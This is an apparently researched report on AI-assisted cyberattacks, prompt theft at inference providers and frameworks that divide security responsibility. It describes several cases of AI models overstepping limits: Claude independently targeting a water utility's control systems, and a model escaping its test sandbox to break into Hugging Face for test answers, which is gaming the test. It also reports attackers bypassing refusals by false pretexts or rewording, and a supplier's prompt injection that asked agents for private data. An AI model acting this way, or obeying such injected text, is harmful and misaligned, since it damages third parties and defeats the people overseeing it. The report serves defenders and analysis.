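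The attacker told Claude that the work was part of a bug bounty, in which an organisation pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. Claude objected when the instructions included deleting logs, because real bounty hunters document what they do. The attacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude a long guide to penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), saved so that it would also influence later sessions. According to SOCRadar, the attacker was running commands on a live tax authority server about 40 minutes after Claude's first refusal. Claude kept refusing some requests throughout the campaign.

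Claude did most of the hands-on work. Over 34 sessions, the attacker's 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands, nearly five per prompt. Claude adapted programs to exploit known flaws, searched for passwords and helped the attacker move between machines. When one attack script failed, Claude revised it eight times in seven minutes.

The attacker used GPT mainly to analyse what they had collected. A program gathered settings, passwords and other details from 305 tax authority servers and sent them to GPT-4.1, which produced 2,597 reports identifying which systems to try next and which credentials to use. The attacker then gave the findings to Claude.

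OpenAI said in February that its tools had refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules, which is hard to reconcile with the 2,597 completed reports. OpenAI may have meant only the requests it recognised as violations. It might have missed others because a request to analyse a server's settings looks much like an administrator's normal work.

### What the attacker took, and what failed

Gambit counts nine compromised organisations. The table shows Gambit's figures for six of them, as listed by SOCRadar. It also includes the responses that Claims Journal reported in February, before the technical report came out.

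| Organisation | What the attacker took, according to Gambit | Response in February |
|---|---|---|
| Federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records | No immediate comment |
| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records | No immediate comment |
| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle records and 3.6 million property-owner records | No immediate comment |
| Jalisco state government | 50,000 patient records and 17,000 records of domestic violence victims | Denied a breach |
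| National electoral institute | 13,800 voter card records | Had found no unauthorised access |
| Monterrey water utility | About 8,500 procurement and bidding records | No immediate comment |

Mexico has about 130 million people, so the 195 million taxpayer records can't each represent a different living taxpayer. They presumably include companies, dead people or duplicates. The attacker also built a service that looked up taxpayers in the authority's live systems and used the results to forge tax certificates.

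In the attack on Monterrey's water utility, Claude explored the office network and found a server connecting that network to the systems that monitor and control water and drainage. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in such systems, but Claude identified the server as a valuable target and tried long lists of likely passwords on it. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems.

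SOCRadar says the utility resisted the attack because it had better patching, maintenance and password practices. The attacker still got into its office network, a compromise Dragos calls significant. Good basic security seems to have stopped the intrusion from spreading further.

### An espionage group and a beginner

In the Mexican case, a person directed Claude prompt by prompt. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a more automated operation, which the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful.

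Its operators told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own and assigned these to many copies of Claude. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting to breaking in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

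Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, based partly on requests arriving at several per second, faster than anyone could have typed them. The request rate is convincing evidence of automation, but some of the automated work was worthless. Claude reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

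A third case involved a much less capable attacker. OALABS, a malware research group, published the case in June 2026, and Ahmed (2026) retold it in August in *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*. The attacker had installed Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on a server he had broken into, and the server's owner copied the attacker's entire working folder. The folder held records of more than 1,000 sessions and of break-ins at 14 or more companies.

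Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the attacker gave vague orders such as "recon this" and left Claude to find exposed services, write the attack programs and collect the data. He usually claimed to be conducting an authorised security test. Across all those sessions, Claude flagged nine policy violations and Codex flagged one, mostly when he asked how to make money from the stolen data. He generally got past them by rewording the request. The records contain no proof that he made any money.

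### Skill, speed or scale

The beginner's case is the best evidence that AI can supply skill, because his prompts show so little of his own. In Monterrey, too, Claude provided knowledge of industrial systems that the attacker did not appear to have. But neither attacker was good at hiding. The beginner asked Claude to edit his CV, which gave his full name, location and education history, and the attacker in Mexico left records of the conversations where Gambit could find them.

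Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found similar carelessness in further AI-assisted intrusions in Mexico between April and June 2026. Those attackers had left the web interface they used to talk to AI models open to the internet. Investigators can read the prompts of attackers who fail to protect them, so beginners are probably over-represented in the public evidence, and it remains hard to tell how much AI helps experts who leave no such records.

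The gain in speed is clearer. Dragos estimates that Claude reduced the time needed to develop attack tools from days or weeks to hours. This is an expert comparison with earlier attacks, since nobody can rerun the intrusion without AI, but the recovered files show that a basic program for controlling compromised machines became fit for serious use within two days.

AI also let a few people attack many targets at once. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, the group whose name a seller used after the Vercel breach. One of them broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. This attacker also copied login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

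None of the three gains requires a new kind of attack. On 24 November 2026 the UK's NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). It found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Dragos found no new techniques in Monterrey, and Anthropic lists stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing as the usual ways attackers get in.

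That conclusion holds for the types of attack, but not for every flaw. Anthropic also describes a Chinese-speaking group that found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in a major security product through automated research with Claude. A lone activist used an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress to take over at least four sites. An organisation can't patch a flaw that only the attacker knows about, but it can still limit what the attacker reaches after exploiting it.

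The main consequence for any organisation, including one that buys AI tools, is less time to fix known weaknesses. Twenty of the programs the attacker used in Mexico exploited flaws already listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Obscurity also offers less protection than it did. Anthropic argues that lower costs make it worthwhile to attack targets that would once have been ignored, and attackers can use a model to quickly understand an unusual system they have never seen before.

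### When the buyer's own AI access is the loot

Misuse affects buyers in a second way, because attackers who do not want to pay for models or use their own names have a reason to steal buyers' access. A thief can sell a stolen model account or API key (the code a program presents to use a paid service), or use it for free while the activity appears to come from its owner.

A team of three software developers in Mexico usually spent $180 a month on Google's Gemini models. On 11 and 12 February 2026, someone used the team's API key to run up $82,314 in charges, according to a developer's Reddit post reported in Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. The developer said the bill would bankrupt the company if Google enforced it. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reports that, according to the team, Google had offered no reduction.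 VPN Central's *Stolen Gemini API Key Turned $180 Bill to $82000 in Two Days* adds that, by the developer's account, Google's support staff cited the shared responsibility model. The whole story comes from the customer, but other companies have reported comparable losses.

Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) describes bills of $25,000 for a software architect and nearly $1 million for an organisation. Okta, which sells login and access software, also cites an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits through a stolen key. Much of the stolen access goes to resellers, who offer 70% to 90% off normal subscription prices. Unit 42 has seen attackers connect stolen credentials to a resale service within minutes of finding them.

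A thief may also use the access for further break-ins. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, according to Anthropic. The beginner in the 14-company case had copied a software developer's entire Claude installation, and OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* found that both of them had been using it. A company whose access is stolen may have to explain to its model provider why its account was used in attacks.

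Anthropic advises customers to protect AI keys as carefully as any other credential for a live system, and to buy access only through authorised channels. One group of fraudulent resellers sold "Claude" access that secretly connected customers to a different model, while the resellers' software stole the customers' real Anthropic logins. Customers can also keep keys out of public code, give each application its own key and set a hard spending limit where the provider offers one. A limit of a few hundred dollars would not have prevented the theft from the Mexican developers, but it would have kept the loss small. According to Okta, some providers log users out and remove their payment cards when they detect abuse.

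### The Hugging Face intrusion, with no human attacker

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found that an automated agent had broken into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset. The company's dataset-processing software could be made to run code inside a dataset, which gave the agent control of a machine. The agent then collected passwords and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. It reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no tampering with the public models and datasets.

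When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which model was responsible. The model turned out to be OpenAI's, and no person had chosen Hugging Face as a target. According to Willison's (2026) summary, the model escaped from its closed test environment during a test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

This prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had reached real organisations. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but Anthropic explains that a configuration error had left the connection open. Neither the company nor its testing partner had noticed. The rate is about one run in 23,500, but a provider that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect such events unless it checks the connection beforehand.

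These cases are not misuse in the usual sense, because nobody had a harmful purpose. Banning customers or checking their identities would not have helped, since the model provider was running the model itself. OpenAI was responsible for containing its test, and Hugging Face was responsible for letting an untrusted dataset run code. The defenders still had to do the same work as after a criminal attack.

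Hugging Face wanted AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it sent no stolen passwords outside the company. Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing such a model before an incident, though it does not argue against safeguards on commercial models.

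### What providers do, and what they miss

Model providers train their models to refuse harmful requests, monitor how customers use them, ban abusive accounts and restrict access to their most capable models. Each of these measures has stopped some attackers, but the cases above show how attackers get round them.

Refusals depend on what the model is told. A penetration tester and a criminal may make exactly the same request, and the model can't see the contract that authorises the tester's work. Stricter refusals would block more criminals but also more defenders. OALABS Research ran into several blocks while building a tool to read the attacker's logs. Its researchers oppose broader refusals because attackers can switch to less restrictive models. Their objection is fair, but they also have a professional interest in permissive models. With ten blocks in over 1,000 of the attacker's sessions,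 refusals could improve considerably before they hindered defenders. For example, a security test would rarely require pricing stolen data for extortion.

Monitoring a customer's activity as a whole can catch misuse that a single refusal misses. This is how Anthropic eventually detected GTG-1002, whose individual tasks looked harmless. The company spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and warned the affected organisations. But a provider can see only its own service. In the Mexican case, Anthropic had records of the break-ins, while OpenAI had records of the analysis. Both companies banned the attacker's accounts, but the theft had been going on for weeks by the time Gambit published its findings. Bans also work poorly against stolen keys, because they cut off the victim while the thief moves to another key. An activist tracked by Anthropic ran a month-long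 campaign using only stolen keys, mixing the requests with those of the keys' owners.

Restricted release has the best record so far. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, only with its less capable ones. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. But Anthropic's finding covers only activity it detected, and the less capable models were good enough for every intrusion described here. The NCSC noted that attackers also use cheap open models, which are not restricted in this way.

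The advice for organisations under attack is mostly the same as before, but they have less time to carry it out. They still need to patch known flaws quickly, replace or isolate unsupported systems, stop reusing passwords and keep important systems separate from the office network. Detection methods need to change more. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and rebuilt it until they did not. Tools that look for known malicious files will miss such programs, so defenders also need to watch for unusual behaviour, such as one account suddenly reading from hundreds of servers. Someone also has to respond to the warnings. After an intrusion that had spread over a weekend, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

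## The Dragos canary test: prompts stolen at companies that run models

Customers of an inference provider can rarely tell whether an intruder in its systems is reading their prompts, which may contain customer records, source code or passwords. From July to November 2026, a team at Dragos, which had examined the Monterrey attack, tested what happened to prompts after customers sent them. HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026).

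The team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, with different fake secrets in each. It found that intruders had broken into three inference providers, some resellers read customers' prompts through their logs, and some services did not honour privacy settings.

### How a secret used only once locates a leak

Each prompt carried a unique web link and canary tokens such as passwords and AWS keys. The AWS keys worked, but they opened only empty accounts that logged all activity. Each secret appeared in a single prompt, so anyone who used it had read that prompt or a copy. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) explains that Dragos could trace each attempted use to the prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

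If a prompt passed through several companies, someone's use of a secret from it does not show which company leaked it. Researchers can narrow down the source by comparing routes. Suppose companies A and B both forward prompts to company C. If secrets leak on both routes, but not when A and B send prompts elsewhere, the leak is probably at C.

Dragos also mapped the routes the requests took. It put an image address in each request, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own network address. It sent slightly faulty requests too, because each router wraps the error message from the next company in one of its own. Of about 2,000 routes it traced, several hundred included a system it could not identify.

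The method misses thieves who never use what they steal. Someone who collects prompts for trade secrets has no reason to try an AWS key, and a careful attacker may suspect a decoy. The count of three compromised providers is therefore a minimum, and an unused secret does not prove that a provider is secure. Links are weaker evidence than keys because a security scanner may open a link automatically, while a legitimate service has no reason to log in with a customer's password.

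### Intruders at three inference providers

The earliest of the three breaches began in mid-July, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). None of the providers knew about the intruders until Dragos told them.

In the largest breach, Dragos had sent a couple of hundred AWS keys to one provider during a few short periods in late October, each key in a single request. The attacker stole every request from those periods. The provider had rejected some of them before any model ran, so Dragos thinks the attacker was copying traffic where it first arrived. In some cases the attacker tried the keys within hours, searched the accounts for files and more credentials, and tried to add new users to keep access. The attacker also tried to switch on Amazon's hosted AI models, which the account owner would have paid for.

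Someone used secrets from two of the providers on a single rented server, so one attacker apparently had access to both. Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers also copied real customers' requests, which the providers handled alongside the decoys.

Dragos has not named the three providers, but several companies have publicly reported their own incidents. The table combines NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) with three incidents summarised in *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026).

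| Company | How outsiders could read prompts | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent published a credential for a private store of prompt samples | Requests to three models, mainly on four days in June and July |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that lacked its full protections | Requests to one DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, 21 October to 8 November |
| Novita | A routing error sent some requests on to the model's developer, MiniMax | No dates given |
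| NEAR AI | An attacker exploited a flaw in the software that runs the models | Requests on one server on 8 November |

Together AI is probably one of the three. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that the stolen samples included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. The company had no incentive to confirm such a finding, so its notice makes the Dragos account more credible.

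### What zero data retention can and cannot do

Some of the stolen requests carried a setting called zero data retention (ZDR). A provider that accepts this setting agrees not to routinely store the prompt or the response after processing the request. But the provider still has to read the prompt, and an intruder can copy it then, so Moore notes that the setting doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

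ZDR limits how many old prompts a thief can take. Suppose a provider normally keeps prompts for 30 days and an intruder has access for two. The intruder can take 32 days' worth of prompts without ZDR, but only two days' worth with it. The thief at Together AI took stored samples, and the company has since made ZDR the default for new accounts.

Some providers, including NEAR AI, offer confidential computing, which runs the model in a protected environment that the operator cannot see into. The intruder at NEAR AI got in through SGLang, the open-source program that ran the models inside that environment, and could have read requests sent in confidential mode. NEAR AI acknowledges that confidential computing does not protect against flaws in the software running inside the environment.

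### Everyone who sees the prompt

Many buyers reach inference providers through an aggregator, which gives them one connection to many models. OpenRouter, for example, offers more than 600 models from over 80 providers, according to *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (Rašić, 2026). OpenRouter passes each request to a provider that meets the customer's requirements, such as the lowest price.

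A prompt may therefore travel from the buyer to an application vendor, then to an aggregator, then to an inference provider, which may forward it to another company. Each company can read the whole prompt and the answer, because encryption protects the text only between companies and each one decrypts it on arrival. A privacy setting binds only the company that receives it from the customer, unless that company passes the setting on and the next one agrees to it.

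Any company that handles prompts can expose them. In October 2026 the AI aggregator 302.ai left a database open to the internet, exposing more than 18 million files, some of them chat records (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*).

Dragos also examined a reseller marketplace where the seller with the lowest price gets the request. Some sellers offered models cheaply, turned on request logging and read the prompts. They seemed to be individuals on home internet connections. One, in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them by hand.

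The same person tested an AWS key that Dragos had sent to a different router, not to the marketplace. That router was quietly forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace, though its operator has since told Dragos that the forwarding has stopped. Buyers who avoided the marketplace could therefore still have had their prompts read there.

### MiniMax and the links in customers' prompts

Dragos also reported that a Chinese AI lab had opened the secret links in over half of the prompts its models received from the team from July to October. For prompts marked ZDR or "no data collection", the share was about two-thirds. Dragos did not name the lab in its post, but Reuters later reported that it was MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026).

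Comparing the routes that requests took made this attribution possible. According to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Невідомі отримали доступ до конфіденційних даних користувачів китайського AI-стартапу MiniMax* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters report, the pattern appeared only when requests reached MiniMax's own cloud, not when other companies ran its models themselves. Prompts sent to some US companies leaked in the same way because those companies forwarded them to MiniMax. One of these companies, Atlas Cloud, had used MiniMax's data centres in Singapore to avoid processing data in China.

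MiniMax said on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including ones marked ZDR, logged the links and automatically opened some to check for threats. It has switched this off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the stored links. It found no sign that prompts or responses had reached third parties.

Much of the evidence fits this explanation. According to OpenRouter's email to customers, reported by 송 (2026) in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, links were opened after a delay of 40 to 130 hours, which is consistent with a system working through a log. Nobody had used the AWS keys in those prompts, which would be expected if the system collected only links. But keeping links for days is still retention, and a private link that opens a document can be as sensitive as a password.

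MiniMax has not explained how one of the links reached a workplace chat. Someone posted it on Feishu, a Chinese messaging service, 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so it concludes that the person who posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. The evidence does not establish this, because the person could have had a stored copy of the link alone. They may even have been investigating Dragos's complaint. MiniMax has also not commented on attempts to download private code collections mentioned in the prompts.

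### OpenRouter's response

OpenRouter announced on 22 November, in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), that it had removed three providers from its platform. It has not named them, and they may not be the three that Dragos found compromised. It also withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints, the access points through which providers offer particular models. Some belonged to providers the researchers had flagged, and OpenRouter included others as a precaution. The tests revealed no breach of OpenRouter's own systems, and the company has notified all customers who may be affected.

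OpenRouter is now adapting the canary method for continuous use and checking whether providers forward requests to others. Providers must pass validation before their endpoints regain ZDR status. The providers were responsible for keeping intruders out and for respecting the settings they had accepted. But OpenRouter was much better placed than any single customer to test whether they did, because it handles far more requests and chooses where they go.

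### A supplier that gave instructions to its customers' agents

A supplier can also inject prompts into a customer's AI agent. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a case from early December. A developer in China had an agent manage his cloud services through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. After about an hour, some ordinary queries returned a long block of English text instead of an answer.

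The text was a prompt injection, delivered by a company the developer was paying. It told the agent to send back the computer's login name and public IP address, the address of the project's code, and the agent's own task and operating instructions, none of which the cloud queries needed.

Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the text. It described the text as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests, and promised to stop sending such countermeasures as prompts. But the developer got the same response to a single request, as long as it included the tool's exact identifier. His earlier heavy use may have left his account flagged. He sent none of the information, and there is no evidence that any other agent did. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any.

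The developer had checked that the response came over a connection with a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud. The check proved who had sent the text, but not that an agent should obey it. A buyer should therefore treat a supplier's responses as untrusted text.

Inference providers and resellers have even more direct influence, because an agent acts on the answers they return. A dishonest provider or reseller could change a command before the agent runs it. Dragos found a marketplace seller that added about 1,000 tokens of hidden text to every prompt, but it did not report any changed commands.

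### What a buyer can check, and what protection costs

A buyer can check which settings it sends and which provider the aggregator reports using, but not whether that provider deletes the prompt, forwards it or has an intruder on its servers. A written division of duties helps only with suppliers the buyer knows about.

On OpenRouter, opting out of training excludes providers that train on customers' data, but not those that only store it. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that, by default, OpenRouter allows providers that may store data, so customers must separately refuse them or restrict requests to ZDR endpoints.

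**Fixed providers.** Rašić argues that customers must vouch for specific providers and allow no others. This keeps prompts away from unknown companies, but the customer loses automatic switching when another provider is cheaper or the chosen one fails. It also would not have kept prompts from MiniMax if the chosen provider was Atlas Cloud, so a buyer should ask whether a provider runs the model on its own servers. Rašić sees the whole affair as broken promises rather than a security breach. That fits the resellers and MiniMax, but not the three break-ins, where a customer who allowed only a compromised provider would have sent it all their prompts.

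Contracting directly with the company that runs the model removes the aggregator and gives the buyer a named party to hold to its promises. Dragos calls this the smallest exposure available from an outside service. The buyer has to manage a separate contract and connection for each supplier, and the supplier can still suffer a breach or share data. One large US provider was still visiting a secret link more than two months after a single request to its search service.

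**Self-hosting.** If a buyer runs a model on its own machines, no inference provider sees the prompts. The software can be free, and the cheapest complete machine Dragos lists costs $6,950. The buyer also needs staff to maintain the system and can use only models with downloadable weights. Dragos thinks self-hosting makes sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work.

Self-hosting also makes the buyer responsible for the server's security. A company that runs its own copy of SGLang has to fix flaws like the one at NEAR AI. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that researchers found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed on the internet, and only 2% of them had a login check at the web server. A company's own server, if badly configured, may be easier to break into than a commercial provider's.

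A buyer can plant its own fake keys (canary tokens) at little cost, provided they open only empty accounts and someone responds to the alarm. They don't prevent theft and can't detect a thief who never tries them, but they may reveal a theft that the provider has missed. One is rarely enough. If a thief copies and tries one secret in twenty, a single canary has a 5% chance of revealing the theft, while 50 in separate prompts have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

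The simplest protection is to keep real secrets out of prompts. This is harder with a coding agent, because it may read a settings file and send the password in it without anyone typing it. Atlas Cloud has told customers who used three MiniMax models to search their prompts and outputs for keys, passwords and private links, and to cancel any they find.

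## The CoSAI framework: dividing responsibility between provider and buyer

Google's support staff reportedly cited the shared responsibility model to the Mexican developers whose Gemini key had been stolen. The model comes from cloud computing. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* explains that an organisation that runs only its own hardware and software is responsible for all of their security, while a cloud customer shares that responsibility with its supplier.

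The *Shared Responsibility Model* from Amazon Web Services (AWS) separates security "of" the cloud, which AWS handles, from security "in" the cloud, which the customer handles. AWS protects the buildings, hardware and networks. The customer's duties depend on the service it rents. A customer renting a virtual server has to update the operating system and configure the firewall. For a storage service, AWS runs the operating system, and the customer looks after its data and access permissions. Some duties, such as patching, fall to both parties, each for the software it runs.

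This division works fairly well because the two parties run separate software. The parts of an AI system are harder to separate. In EchoLeak, OpenAI's model, running inside a Microsoft application, processed a stranger's email and a customer's files as one sequence of text.

### Five layers, each with an owner

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, approved its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* on 26 May 2026. The framework splits an AI system into five layers. Its main principle is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party, which answers for the result even if others do some of the work.

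- **AI business and usage.** The buyer sets the rules for using AI, trains its staff and meets the regulations of its sector.
- **AI information.** The buyer classifies its data, decides what the system may read and looks for AI tools that nobody approved.
- **AI application.** The application developer secures the product's design and data connections, checks inputs and gives people a way to stop an agent.
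- **AI platform.** The company hosting the model secures the servers, keeps customers apart and supplies the tools for managing access.
- **AI model provider.** The model provider checks the sources of its training data, tests the model against attacks and discloses known weaknesses.

Contributors to the framework included Anthropic, Meta, IBM and Cisco (CoSAI, 2026). Model providers therefore helped write their own duties, although the coalition cautions that its members do not necessarily share the views in the framework.

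CoSAI applies the layers to an example in which a prompt injection makes a customer-service chatbot reveal personal data from a connected database. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting it, and the platform provider for the isolation that limits the damage. The application developer is responsible for the input checks and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The buyer is responsible for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach and preparing for incidents. CoSAI hopes the parties will then ask which controls failed and who must repair them, instead of arguing over blame.

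Accountability for an agent's actions also depends on how independently it acts. When a person starts every step, the user or buyer is accountable. When the agent carries out whole plans, after approval or under supervision, the application developer is accountable. At the two highest of CoSAI's six levels of autonomy, where people handle only exceptions or review the work afterwards, the developer shares accountability with the supplier of the agent platform. The buyer remains accountable for the limits on what the agent may do.

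### From a finished product to a self-run model

A buyer takes on more duties as it runs more of the system itself. Suppose an insurer wants an assistant that answers questions about claims. If it buys a finished product, it mainly has to govern its own data and how its employees use the product. If it builds the assistant on a platform that provides models, such as Amazon Bedrock, it becomes the application developer and has to design the safeguards and tool permissions. If it runs a downloaded model on rented servers, it also has to secure and monitor the software that runs the model.

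CoSAI's example for prompts shows the shift in more detail. It names who is answerable for each part of a prompt.

| Part of the prompt | Self-run on rented infrastructure | Built on a platform | Finished product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's question | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| The system prompt, which holds the application's standing instructions | Customer | Customer | Application developer |
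| Retrieved documents | Customer | Shared | Application developer |
| Prompts for an agent's planning and use of tools | Customer | Agent platform provider | Application developer |
| The model's built-in safety prompts | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

This division is sensible for EchoLeak, where the email was a retrieved document in a finished product, so Microsoft was responsible for dealing with it. It works less well for SearchLeak, the later attack on Copilot, where part of a link's address reached Copilot as if the victim had typed it. Read literally, the table classes that text as the user's question and makes the customer responsible, but only Microsoft could change how Copilot treated requests from links.

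The row for retrieved documents can instead assign too much responsibility to the vendor. If someone plants a false refund policy in a buyer's document store, the vendor of a finished product becomes responsible for a document it has never seen.

### Where AWS, Microsoft and the Frontier Model Forum draw the line

*Prompt injection security*, part of AWS's documentation for Bedrock, makes the customer responsible for preventing prompt injection. AWS compares this to SQL injection, where it supplies a secure database engine and customers have to write applications that attackers can't exploit. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called this comparison dangerous. AWS also recommends parameterised queries, which can protect a database behind the assistant but cannot separate instructions from data in a prompt. Its other advice, such as least privilege, regular testing and using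 AWS's own filter for attacks, is more useful.

AWS and CoSAI disagree less than they seem to. The "customer" in the Bedrock documentation is whoever builds on Bedrock, often an application vendor, and CoSAI also makes the builder responsible for an application's safeguards. They differ over who is responsible when a model is easy to hijack. AWS divides responsibility for prompt injection between itself and the customer, and leaves this weakness to the customer, while CoSAI assigns it to the model provider. CoSAI's approach is fairer because the provider can train the model to resist attacks.

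Microsoft divides AI systems into three layers (platform, application and usage) and generally holds whoever performs a task responsible for securing it. It has built safety filters into both its platform and its finished products. Customers who use a finished product must still manage how people use it and secure the data those people provide or generate, according to a Microsoft e-book. Microsoft, which sells finished products such as Copilot, recommends that organisations start with them because they leave the least to design and secure. The advice suits a company without AI specialists, but such a company then depends on the vendor to fix vulnerabilities, as Copilot's customers did with EchoLeak.

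The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, divides responsibility among developers, deployers and users rather than looking for a single accountable party. In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, the Forum accepts that model developers still have work to do against prompt injection and poisoned memory. It expects deployers to isolate agents, restrict their access and monitor them, and users to decide how much permission to grant. It says each actor should get guidance for the layers it directly controls.

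| Risk | CoSAI | AWS | Microsoft | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Model provider for known susceptibility; application developer for safeguards; buyer for data classification | The customer building on Bedrock | Whoever runs each layer | Developer strengthens the model; deployer limits access; user limits permissions |
| Data poisoning | Model provider for its training data; buyer for data it adds | Customer for its own data | Platform operator for training data; customer for its own data | Developer works on defences against poisoned memory |
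| Misuse | Model provider for the model's safety systems; buyer for its employees' use | No specific assignment | Platform operator filters harmful requests; customer sets rules for its users | Treats attackers who use agents as weapons as a separate subject |
| Data leakage | Platform provider for isolation; application developer for access controls; buyer for classification | AWS for infrastructure; customer for applications, data and permissions | Each operator for its own layer; customer for access and data governance | Deployer limits access and monitors; user limits permissions |

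These divisions fit misuse worst because they allocate work among the companies that supply and use a system, and the victim may be neither. The Mexican tax authority, for example, was neither a supplier nor a customer of the system used to attack it.

### Who knows and who can act

The case for making the buyer mostly responsible rests on what the buyer knows. Only the insurer knows which of its files hold medical histories and whether its claims assistant ever needs to email anyone outside the company. The model provider sees neither all the permissions nor the work they are for. Controls outside the model are also more dependable than the model's own judgement. On prompt injection, *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) concludes that something outside the model must enforce which instructions have authority, because a system can lose track of this.

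Buyers do not always control the safeguards outside the model. The link filter and the list of permitted domains that failed in EchoLeak were both outside the model, but they belonged to Microsoft.

Only the provider can retrain a model, inspect the weights of one that it rents out or search its own servers for intruders. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of AI services, 50 of which proposed defences. Customers could deploy 20 of these defences without the provider's help. The other 30, including every cryptographic and hardware method, needed the provider. These counts do not measure how much protection each defence gives, and one strict limit on permissions may protect more than several filters. The review's "customers" also include developers who build on a model, so the buyer of a finished product could probably deploy fewer than 20.

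Zhou and colleagues also describe an audit of 17 commercial services in late 2024. Eight stored parts of prompts to speed up later requests, and seven of those shared the store between users. Differences in response time can then help one customer guess another's prompt. Customers can't separate the store themselves because the provider runs it.

A buyer may not be able to tell which model it is using. In a mid-2024 audit of nine providers offering four of Meta's Llama models, 11 of 31 endpoints produced outputs that differed statistically from those of the published weights. The auditors could detect this because they had the weights for comparison. With a closed model, auditors using the same method can only detect that a service has changed since an earlier test.

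A provider's repair also reaches all its customers at once, as Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak did.

### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries who should address 24 risks from AI. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Experts rated responsibility only for risks within their expertise, which for 103 of them included security flaws in AI systems.

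The scale ran from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose models received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did for most. Users and other affected people received moderate ratings at most.

One expert said the panel's consensus was that model developers were primarily responsible for security flaws, and called this "wrong-headed". This expert argued that the vulnerability lies in the whole system, so whoever deploys the model must manage it. Another argued on similar grounds that deployers are primarily responsible for privacy, because they choose the suppliers, decide what to log and how long to keep it, and make the promises to users. "Responsibility should track control over exposure", this expert wrote. Saeri and colleagues selected comments partly for reflecting patterns among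 several experts, so others on the panel probably held similar views.

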